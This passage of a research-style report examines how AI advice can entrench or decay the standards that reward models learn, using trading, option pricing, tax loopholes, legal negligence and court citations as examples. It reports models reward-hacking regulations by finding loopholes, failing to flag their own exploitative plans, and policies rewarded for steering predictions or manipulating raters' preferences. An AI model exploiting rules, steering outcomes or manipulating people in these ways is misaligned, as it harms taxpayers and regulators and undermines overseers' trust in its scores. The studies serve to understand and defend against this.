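The conclusions conflict only if both apply to the same investors at the same time. Institutions may use ChatGPT to read company accounts faster while retail investors use it in ways that make them trade alike. *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast between two websites. AI-written content improved how prices absorbed information on Seeking Alpha, which curates its articles, but amplified uninformed trading on the Reddit forum WallStreetBets.

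Timing may matter as well. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models a market in which AI first makes trading better informed, but further adoption makes traders' errors more alike. Its estimates suggest that efficiency gains peaked in October 2023, about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch. The outages Cheng and colleagues studied all came before then, while He's sample extends beyond it. According to Lee, Cheng also warns that the benefits might not last once everyone uses ChatGPT.

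Neither outage study observed what investors asked ChatGPT or what it told them. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) used records from an AI platform and found that the overall tone of the platform's answers correlated with unusual share returns on the same day. But the same news may have affected both the answers and the prices.

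Using several AI providers may not prevent herding. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios and found that more capable models made more similar errors. Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference. A bank using assistants from several providers could keep working through an outage at one of them, but its assistants might still make the same mistake.

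### The Black-Scholes formula

Option pricing shows that followers can first make a model more accurate and later leave it wrong. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of finance, tells this history in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it works as insurance against a fall. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the value of options. For a put on a share that pays no dividends, it gives

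put price = K × e^(−rT) × N(−d₂) − S × N(−d₁)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

where S is the share price, K is the fixed selling price, T is the number of years left, r is the interest rate and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The remaining input, σ, is the share's volatility, which traders have to estimate.

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year, and at first its prices often differed considerably from the formula's. Black sold sheets of calculated prices to traders, who used them to buy options that looked cheap and sell ones that looked expensive. These trades pushed prices towards the formula's, and by the mid-1980s the two matched closely. MacKenzie attributes this partly to the sheets and partly to trading becoming cheaper and easier, which made the real market more like the idealised one in the formula.

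On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than 20% in a day, which the formula treats as practically impossible at normal levels of volatility. Some large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from option theory of selling as prices fall. MacKenzie suggests that this selling may have made the crash worse, although economists disagree about how much it contributed.

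After the crash, traders charged more for protection against large falls than the formula gives with the same volatility for every option. They still used the formula, but they entered a higher volatility for options that protected against a crash. For example, if a share costs $100 and the interest rate is zero, the formula values a three-month right to sell it for $80 at about $0.04 when volatility is 20%, and at about $0.40 when volatility is 30%.

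To the extent that the sheets caused the close match, the formula became entrenched before 1987 and decayed afterwards. A reward model trained on option prices from 1986 would have scored the formula's answers highly, and new prices from that year would have confirmed the scores. But many traders who set those prices were using the formula, so the match was weak evidence that crashes were as rare as the formula assumed.

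## Tax and regulatory advice that prompts new rules

A tax rule changes only when a legislature, court or tax authority acts, whereas share prices react to traders without anyone deciding to change them. One reason to act is that too many people are using a gap in the rule.

Suppose a developer rewards a tax assistant for the tax that its advice saves. The highest scores then go to advice that minimizes tax within the letter of the rules, even when it defeats their purpose. As the assistant recommends one such strategy to more people, revenue falls, and the tax authority changes the rule to block it. The reward model still scores the strategy highly because its labels record savings from before the change. The assistant therefore keeps recommending a strategy that no longer works until the developer replaces those labels.

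A reward for tax saved would be easy to build. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a set of tests on Chinese tax practice, includes a task in which models propose tax plans for companies and calculate the savings. Human advisers have many times devised tax schemes that prompted new rules, and the IRS keeps a public list of the avoidance schemes it has identified.

### Two effects of an amendment

An amendment can make some old labels wrong and shift the policy toward options whose labels are still right. In an invented example, an assistant chooses between an ordinary claim and two avoidance strategies, X and Y, and its reward is the tax saved. As before, training multiplies each option's starting share by exp(saving/β) and rescales the shares to 100%, with the penalty strength β set to $200. The legislature then closes X.

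| | Ordinary claim | Strategy X | Strategy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving before the amendment | $300 | $1,000 | $900 |
| Saving after the amendment | $300 | $0 | $900 |
| Share of advice before training | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Share after training on the old savings | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Share after retraining on the new savings | 83% | 0.2% | 17% |

If the developer doesn't retrain, the assistant still recommends X to 22% of users, although X no longer saves them anything. Retraining corrects this but also raises Y's share from 13% to 17%, even though Y's label was already correct. Without the penalty, the assistant would have recommended X to everyone and then Y to everyone.

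Fresh labels can't correct the move to Y, because the reward model's score for Y is accurate until the authority closes Y too. If nobody had used Y before, the reward model would have no labels for it and would have to score it by its resemblance to other strategies, possibly including X.

### A simulation of loopholes and patches

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what a policy does when an authority keeps closing loopholes. Their simulation, SocioHack, contains 72 rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading and bankruptcy, without the amendments that closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those as fiction, in settings such as a magical academy.

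Each round of training has four steps:

1. A language model with 30 billion parameters reads the rules, the scoring criteria and all the patches so far. The prompt asks for a high score and doesn't mention loopholes. The model writes six plans.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It matches each plan to a fixed list of actions, works out their effects from fixed rules and adds up the points.
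3. A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. The others earn more the higher they rank among the six, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
4. Gemini writes a patch against each successful loophole, and the next round starts with the longer list.

After ten rounds, or 60 plans, Liu and colleagues compared the strategies with the amendments they had removed from the 32 real regulations. Recall is the share of those amendments that closed a loophole used by at least one strategy. Precision is the share of strategies that matched at least one amendment.

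| Method, with the same number of plans | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Training with patches | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| All plans at once, with no training or new patches | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting with patches, but no training | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |

Training worked best, but the untrained model found more than half of the loopholes just by trying for a high score. On the fictional systems, the model did better without training, with a recall of 60.60% against 52.10%. Rewarding results therefore seems to draw on an ability the model already has.

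The model's pretraining data probably described some of the real loopholes, which would make them easier to find. Its results on the fictional systems suggest that it didn't depend on those descriptions. After the same training, four other open-weight models, most of them much smaller, had a recall of 46–52% on the real regulations.

When Liu and colleagues multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. Adding a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, didn't help much either. On three of the real regulations, recall averaged 70% without the KL penalty and 67–73% with it, depending on its strength. This is probably because the starting policy was already close to many loopholes.

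### From 10 rounds to 100

Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations.

| Rule system | Different loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
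| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

Scores stopped improving by the halfway point, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the end. Many patches restricted whatever had earned the points but not the underlying mechanism. Later plans often used the same mechanism, reworded to comply with the patches, so some of the 65 airline loopholes may be variants of one another. In the last round, no plan passed the checks in four of the five systems, which suggests new loopholes had at least become harder to find.

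Patches in SocioHack stay in force, so the policy has to keep changing. This differs from the deduction model, where the predictions cycled back to their starting point once a crackdown ended.

The reward in SocioHack is also always up to date. A patched strategy earns nothing from the next round on, whereas a real reward model would keep rewarding it until someone collected new labels. The simulation therefore shows a model searching for new gaps in the rules, but not old scores becoming wrong as the rules change. A developer with a year-old reward model could have both problems.

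The simulated authority is much simpler than a real one. It responds after every round, catches every successful loophole, and uses a language model to write its patches. A real legislature may take years to respond, but it can write a broad rule that blocks many related strategies at once. The simulator's rules for what each action causes are fixed, so nobody in it learns, gives up or goes to court.

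Human checks support the scoring. Gemini also matched strategies to amendments, and its matches agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The two people who first labelled those pairs agreed with each other on only 83. In a separate check, people judged the simulator's translation of plans into actions reasonable 90% of the time. But Liu and colleagues didn't test the strongest commercial models, and the experiment didn't measure any effect on real law.

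### The order of reforms in drug patents

One of the real regulations was the Hatch-Waxman Act, the American law on approving generic drugs. When a generic company applies for approval, a patent lawsuit by the brand-name manufacturer can delay the decision by 30 months. Brand-name manufacturers had found ways to obtain several delays. The first patch in the simulation allowed only one delay, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited settlements in which a brand-name manufacturer pays a generic company to stay off the market. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such settlements could break competition law.

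Later patches resembled bills that Congress had still not passed in 2026, including limits on changing a drug slightly to move patients away from a version about to face competition.

The match rests on just two completed reforms, and a random ordering of two events would be correct half the time. The model's training data probably included accounts of both reforms and of the pending bills. Liu and colleagues call the match a tendency, because the search follows reward, not dates. If this tendency held more widely, a developer could use the search to predict which labels were likely to become wrong next.

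### Loopholes that the model didn't flag

Liu and colleagues also asked the model to review the strategies it had found, and it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative, on average. It was more reliable when a strategy raised an explicit legal or ethical issue, and tended to miss those that relied on unclear procedures or on how several rules interact.

Refusals also offered little protection. The model often refused when asked outright to hack the system and find a loophole, but almost never refused when asked to pursue a high score, even though the resulting plans also used loopholes. A developer who asked a similar model to penalize exploitative tax advice would probably miss most of it.

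### Tax strategies from language models

SocioHack covers many kinds of rule, while Blair-Stanek and colleagues looked only at American tax law and had an expert check the results. They built a dataset of 36 known avoidance strategies, 29 of them from the IRS register. For each one they recorded the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation, the goals, the steps and a legal analysis. Each strategy took at least nine hours of expert work, because the public descriptions leave out the details that would make a scheme usable.

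The researchers asked models whether each strategy was viable and whether it was correct. A strategy is viable if it has a reasonable basis in law, which can protect taxpayers from penalties if they disclose it, and correct if it would succeed in court. Many strategies are viable but not correct, and people who use them hope to avoid an audit. An outcome label of "accepted" could therefore mean only that nobody audited the strategy.

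Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether models could recognise a failure by changing one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could not work. OpenAI's o3 still called 12 of them viable, compared with 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31 for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini, Claude and o3 called none of them correct, but the researchers had revised the altered steps until none of those three models did.

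Two older models then wrote complete strategies from only the law, the situation and the goals. An expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies and 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36 would work. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new, because the researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier version. It combines existing rules on shared investment funds so that a taxpayer receives most of a loss while other investors receive most of the matching gain.

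Models were poor at grading these strategies. Their agreement with the expert's ranking was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Claude gave half the strategies a higher grade than the expert did. A policy trained against such a grader would be rewarded for schemes that had never worked.

An authority doesn't need a new rule to reject a scheme that already fails under existing law. It can refuse the claims, as the IRS did with the false tax credits that spread on social media. Only advice that succeeds under existing law gives a legislature a reason to change it. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably produce more strategies that work, so amendments may become a more common response than penalties.

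### Searching a formal model of the law

A computer can also search for loopholes without relying on a language model's judgement, if someone first turns the law into exact rules. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) does this for a selection of American, European and Bermudian laws. Its prototype treats tax planning as a series of moves. A company can set up a subsidiary, license a patent to it or transfer the patent, and the rules determine which moves are legal and what tax the company owes.

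The program generated many corporate structures that did the same business in the same four countries, then ranked them by profit after tax. Under a neutral tax system, all of them would have earned about the same. Instead, profits dropped in sharp steps down the ranking, which suggested that some groups of structures benefited from a loophole.

Plans in the most profitable group relied more on two Dutch provisions, each of which appeared about 2.9 times per plan, compared with at most 0.6 times in the other groups. Both provisions are part of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinational companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

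Finally, a rule-learning program looked for a pattern that would separate the most profitable structures from the rest. It identified 67% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others. (The paper attaches these two rates to the opposite groups, but only this reading fits its figures for precision and accuracy.)

The prototype recovered a famous scheme from laws the researchers had chosen for their relevance to it, which is far easier than finding an unknown scheme in a whole tax code. Fratrič and colleagues say the main obstacle is translating law into formal rules, because even the larger language models they tried weren't reliable enough. Newer models may have reduced this problem. *Law And Order* (2026) tests seven models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, on turning tax forms and their instructions into working programs, using 51 sample tax returns. However, calculating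 a return is a narrower task than representing everything a taxpayer may legally do.

### How authorities could close gaps first

An authority could run the same searches on a draft law. Liu and colleagues suggest training a model against proposed rules before they take effect, with experts checking every loophole it reports. Fratrič and colleagues would like every new law to be tested publicly in this way. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to IRS researchers but published only five, to avoid helping people who want to use them.

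Closing a gap in the tax rules before anyone uses it would also help developers. The training labels would then record no savings from the gap, so reward models wouldn't learn to favor advice that exploits it.

Tools for finding flaws in law are starting to appear, but they are well behind those for software. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), which examines undiscovered flaws in legislation, points out that legal systems have no automated tests and often involve several overlapping jurisdictions. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o detected a known inconsistency in the American tax code with only one of three prompts. The study recommends using a language model to translate the statute into formal rules and a logic program to check them for contradictions.

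Early testing would still miss many loopholes. A recall of 61% means that the model failed to find 39% of those that regulators later had to close, and an adviser needs only one. Checking would also take a lot of time. If an expert spent nine hours on each candidate, the 65 airline loopholes alone would take almost 600 hours. The long runs also suggest that an authority should amend its rules to address the mechanism behind a loophole, since blocking only one version encourages advisers to look for another.

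The known AI projects at tax authorities so far concern enforcement and computer security rather than finding gaps in tax law. An official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development said that some authorities had cut the time needed to track unpaid value-added tax from nine months to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Wants to Test Its Systems With Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in its computer systems. Faster enforcement could still shorten the cycle, because an authority that detects a strategy sooner can also close it sooner.

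### Official responses to AI tax advice

There appears to be no documented case of a tax authority, legislature or regulator changing its rules or guidance because of advice from an AI system, so the link between AI advice and new rules is untested.

In an Adobe survey, 26% of American workers planned to use AI to help with their tax returns, up from 11% a year earlier (Shibu, 2026, *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*).

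Officials have responded with warnings and with chatbots of their own, neither of which changes what a taxpayer may claim. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, cautions in *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) that AI may not answer complex tax questions accurately. In Britain, the government's app now includes a chatbot that draws on about 80,000 official web pages to answer tax questions, according to ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026). The IRS also has chatbots, and Cohn's *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (2026) reports that their mistakes could lead people to file incorrect returns.

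The closest thing to a new rule is a British proposal about inspecting records. The UK government's *Clause 1* (2026) says existing law dates from when tax records were usually kept on a single computer. The amendment would let HMRC officers already entitled to see a record also examine the software and program logic through which they find it. International Business Times UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (2026) reports that this could cover tax calculations made by AI, although the draft doesn't explicitly allow access to whole conversations. The government attributes the proposal to the spread of digital record-keeping, not to AI advice.

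Tax advice from people can prompt new laws. A statement to the UK Parliament announced draft laws against the promoters of mass-marketed avoidance schemes, including new powers over those who own or control the promoting organisations. An AI assistant that gave the same advice to millions of people might provoke a similar reaction, but its influence would be harder to identify because it gives advice in private conversations, whereas a promoter sells a recognisable scheme under its own name. A tax return doesn't normally show who suggested a claim, so an authority could close a loophole that AI had made popular without knowing that AI was involved.

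## How advice can make its own standard come true

When a legislature closes a loophole, new labels show that the old ones have become wrong. If the tax office accepts the practice instead, new labels agree with the old ones and retraining has nothing to correct. The argument that a reward model can entrench itself this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people receive similar advice and follow it.
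2. The standard depends partly on what people do or believe.
3. The developer draws new labels from the world that the advice has changed.
4. Retraining therefore confirms the old scores.

The conclusion follows only if the effects are large enough. Suppose that without the tax assistant, half of advisers would recommend claiming for a home workplace and half of taxpayers would claim. The reward model's verdict is 0.82, so with β = 0.5 the assistant recommends claiming 95% of the time. A share f of taxpayers follow its advice, and advisers give taxpayers' behaviour a weight of w when they judge whether a claim is acceptable. Then

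new standard = 0.50 + f × w × (0.95 − 0.50)

The developer collects ratings that match the new standard, retrains both models, and the cycle repeats.

| Weight of practice, w | Share who follow the advice, f | Standard after one, two and three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% | 0.86, 0.88, 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.68, 0.63, 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 26% | 0.62, 0.56, 0.53 |

Only the first row shows entrenchment. In the other two, each round of retraining brings the standard closer to the 0.50 that would have held without the assistant. Near an even split, policy training multiplies a small lean in the ratings by 1/β, and a fraction f × w of the result carries over into the next round's ratings through people's behaviour. The lean therefore grows if f × w is greater than β and fades if it is smaller. A weaker penalty on the policy means a smaller β, so entrenchment can occur at a lower f × w.

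There is fairly good evidence that people receive similar advice. Different language models tend to make the same errors, and small investors seem to trade more alike when ChatGPT is available. There is much less evidence that people follow AI advice on law or tax. The 26% in the last row is the share of American workers in the Adobe survey who planned to use AI for their tax returns, and some of them will have ignored its advice.

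### Standards based on ordinary practice

The law often takes its standards from the behaviour it regulates. Courts interpret an unclear contract by the customs of the trade, and they judge negligence partly by what an ordinary careful person would do. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, describes how excessive caution can therefore raise the legal standard. A doctor is almost sure that a swollen lymph node is only infected, but orders an unnecessary ultrasound in case the patient sues. Other doctors do the same until the ultrasound becomes normal practice. Reasonable care then requires it, and a doctor who wants to be safer than the standard has to order a biopsy as well.

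Gibson calls this "doctrinal feedback". It requires a legal standard that refers to practice, and a practice that keeps departing from that standard. He illustrates the range of w with speed limits. A limit of 55 miles per hour stays at 55 even if everyone drives at 70, so w is zero. A limit that matched yesterday's average speed would have a w of 1. A rule to drive at a "safe" speed falls in between, because a court would consider both what other drivers do and what causes accidents.

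The legal standard for medical negligence depends almost entirely on what doctors usually do, because courts nearly always defer to the profession's customs. A judge can even exclude evidence that a customary treatment doesn't work. If an AI assistant persuaded most doctors to order a particular ultrasound, expert raters would be right to say that the law now required it.

Courts defer less in other negligence cases. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new safety device, and that courts must decide what care requires. Advice could make a careless practice universal in such an industry without making it lawful.

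The direction of the feedback depends on what people stand to gain. Gibson draws on Calfee and Craswell, who showed that people do more than an unclear rule requires when extra caution is a small burden and a violation carries a large penalty. They do less when the gains are large and they will probably avoid liability. Cautious advice therefore seems more likely to reinforce itself in medicine, and aggressive advice in tax. Gibson adds that feedback may never start if some people are cautious and others take risks. An assistant that gave everyone the same advice could reduce that variety.

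Tax law, however, limits the weight of professional opinion. An American taxpayer can usually avoid a penalty for underpaying if the position they took had "substantial authority". Treasury regulations count statutes, court decisions and official rulings as authority, but exclude the opinions of tax professionals. Even if every adviser in the country favoured claiming the broadband bill, their opinions would add no authority until a court or the tax office agreed.

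Ratings could still change before the law does, as advisers get used to seeing the claim. New labels would then match the reward model's old scores, making the model look accurate. If a court later rejected the claim, the model would suddenly be wrong.

Entrenchment cannot happen with a rate fixed by statute. If the law sets a sales tax at 20%, the rate stays at 20% until the legislature decides to change it, no matter how many people an assistant tells otherwise.

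### Beliefs that come back as evidence

People's beliefs can also feed back into the advice they receive. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people and an AI adviser, all trying to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone makes a new, imprecise measurement. The adviser combines people's current estimates, discounting their confidence by a factor λ₁. Each person then combines the adviser's estimate with their own measurements, discounting the adviser's confidence by a factor λ₂. A factor of 1 means trusting the other party's estimate as much as one's own.

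The adviser's estimate already contains each person's earlier estimate, but people treat it as independent evidence. They therefore count their own measurements twice, and the adviser learns from the result. If N is the number of people plus the adviser, each round trip multiplies this borrowed confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right number. If it is above 1, early errors gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them, so the group becomes certain of a wrong number. In simulations, the groups approached the truth when the product was 0.9, and all 15 settled on a wrong number when it was 1.1.

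With 100 people, λ₁ and λ₂ need only be slightly above 0.1 for lock-in, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But this assumes that the adviser adds up the confidence of all 100. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/100, and lock-in would require people to trust the adviser more than their own evidence. Many taxpayers may do so, but the qualified advisers who rate answers probably don't. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to discount opinions more as the group behind them grows.

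The true number in this model never changes, so the model describes people who come to agree on an error, whereas entrenchment requires the standard itself to change. A developer who used these people as raters would measure a low error in both cases.

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation with opinions instead of numbers. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising the copies' opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. This isn't very surprising, since the copies were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence. The model's own leanings may also have determined which extreme they reached.

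The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged the concepts from these conversations in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

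On this measure, diversity fell over the year among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main test was whether this trend turned downwards when the website switched to a newer model version, which might have learned from more recent users. It did at all three switches that could be tested, with p-values below 0.05.

Other measures of diversity gave weaker results. For the last switch of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the downturn was statistically significant on only two of six measures, and on one of the others the trend turned upwards. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for factors such as time and language, all six measures showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were significant, and the main measure had a p-value of 0.07.

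The drop in diversity could have several other explanations. A new version of a model may answer differently and so attract different questions, even if it has learned nothing from its users. People may have moved some tasks from one model to the other. Something else may have happened around the time of a switch, and the researchers acknowledge that their method is vulnerable to this. They say they don't yet know why diversity dropped. The data also record what people wrote about, which can become narrower without anyone changing their mind.

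### Raters who learn to fit the formula

New labels can also match a reward model because the developer has changed how raters choose. Training assumes that a formula connects people's goals to their choices, but real choices often don't fit it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the formula.

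Participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a grid game. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. The two main formulas in the experiments were partial return, which adds up the points earned along a path, and regret, which measures how far the moves fall short of the best possible play.

The two formulas can predict different choices. Suppose path A makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, while path B makes three moves straight towards the goal. A scores −1 and B scores −3, so the partial return formula predicts that 88% of people will choose A. But A scores only two points more than B and leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal. A's regret is therefore 4 and B's is 0, so the regret formula predicts that 98% will choose B.

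The researchers tested four ways to influence people's choices:

| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's points or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to apply the formula | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game and test it in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

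For partial return, the question was changed from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In a version of the game with random events, a new wording moved people significantly towards a formula other than the intended one. A tax adviser might similarly choose one answer when asked which gives the client a better result and another when asked which shows better judgement.

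The study aimed to build better reward models, and in most comparisons its methods worked. The researchers first taught everyone the point values, then tried to change only how people used them. But the same methods could hide a problem in law. If a developer trained new raters with examples that the current reward model scored highly, the raters' labels might agree with the model more each year, even if the profession's view had not changed. The study did not test this, and its evidence comes from small groups playing a game.

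### When training rewards influence

A developer can unintentionally reward a policy for changing people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this by adding a person's state of mind, θ, to the usual model of reinforcement learning. This state determines how the person scores each action, and the AI's actions can change it.

When a model's advice can change a person's preferences, the developer has to decide whether to use the person's judgement from before, during or after that influence. If preferences were fixed, it wouldn't matter when the person gave a score. A developer who assumes they are fixed never makes this decision, so the way the training data is collected determines which judgement is used.

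In one example, an AI system can choose to show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates them and scores the action −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who scores it +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, three rounds of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and the best policy is to convert him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps.

Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF for language models can reward influence even more strongly, because the rater scores an answer after reading it. An answer that persuades the rater therefore earns a high score, whatever the rater thought beforehand.

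Planning only a few steps ahead would protect Bob, since influencing him takes three steps to pay off. But clickbait pays immediately and costs the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead would choose it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward changing the person, as with Bob |
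| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on those views, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
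| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Misses delayed harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of views chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, all of whom must do at least as well as without the AI | The versions may disagree so much that the AI can only do nothing |

The natural shifts objective would judge tax advice against the advice-free baseline. That would remove the reward for making a weak claim normal. But if the assistant found a court ruling that advisers had overlooked, and the ruling changed their minds, the objective would still use their earlier, less informed view.

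The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove only that each objective can fail. They don't show how often a real system would.

### How a model could learn to steer

A reward model trained on past labels gets no direct credit for changing future ones. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a predictor could nevertheless come to steer outcomes:

- **Search:** the model considers several predictions and picks the one with the best expected score, including its effect on the outcome.
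- **Selection:** developers or markets keep the models that perform best, and some perform well because they steer.
- **Generalisation:** a model that learned from historical data moves to a setting where its predictions affect the outcome.
- **Other training methods:** developers build the model by a process other than gradient-based training.

Selection seems the easiest way for tax advice to make its own standard come true, because the model giving the advice doesn't have to plan anything. In the deduction model with a = 0.5, an exaggerated prediction had a lower error than the accurate one. A developer who tried each prediction in a different country would keep the exaggerated one.

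Hudson gives an example in which steering would be deadly. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the care and 20% with it. The prediction with the best expected score is exactly 70%, so these patients don't receive the care. Its expected squared error is 0.13, compared with about 0.42 for a prediction just above the threshold.

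The proposed remedy is to have at least two predictors forecast the result of each possible action, and to score each predictor relative to the others. Making the outcome easier to predict then helps all the predictors equally, so none gains by steering it. In a simple simulation, this could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. It would not prevent entrenchment in general, because advice can change a standard even when the model isn't rewarded for changing it.

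### Invented cases in court orders

Courts offer a rough test of whether AI errors can become part of a standard. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares precedent to training data, because each decision gives later judges something to reason from. If a judge relies on a case that an AI system invented, other lawyers can then cite that judge's decision.

The first step happened in a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Judge Watkins, 2025), when a trial court refused to reopen the case in an order that relied on two non-existent decisions. The husband's lawyer had cited both in an earlier filing and appears to have drafted the order. In her brief on appeal, 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeal court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could. It suspected that AI was involved but made no finding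 about how the fake cases got into the order.

Two federal judges who withdrew faulty orders the same year both admitted that their staff had used AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. In Mississippi, Judge Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. The court replaced the order three days later, after the defendants pointed out errors. Wingate removed the original from public view, partly so that nobody would cite it in future cases. His staff now attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final draft.

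The New Jersey error spread further, into a second lawsuit. Judge Julien Neals had issued an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. A letter from the company's lawyer, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), listed three cases whose outcomes the opinion had stated backwards and numerous quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. By then, lawyers in another securities case had already cited the opinion. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that they said they would withdraw the citation after opposing lawyers pointed out some of the errors. *NJ Judge Files Corrected Version Of Error-Filled Opinion* (Konnath, 2025) reports that Neals filed a corrected opinion in August.

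The problem continued in a murder case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). A trial court denied Hannah Payne a new trial, relying on a prosecutor's brief that cited non-existent cases. When Payne appealed, the prosecutor again cited cases that did not support the prosecution's argument. Georgia's Supreme Court cancelled the trial court's order, sent the case back and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

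Courts corrected the errors in all four cases, so this record contains no example of an invented citation that became accepted law. But it includes only errors that someone noticed. A fake case is also unusually easy to expose, because a lawyer can look it up and find that it doesn't exist. A weak interpretation of a real case would be harder to dismiss, and later judges might accept it.

Litigation also gives opposing lawyers a strong reason to check each other's work. A taxpayer who files a return has no opponent to check it, and the tax office examines only some returns. A plausible but unsound claim could therefore become common long before anyone challenged it.

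## How to tell decay from entrenchment

New labels can show that a reward model has decayed, but they can't distinguish entrenchment from an unchanged standard, because the measured error is low in both cases.

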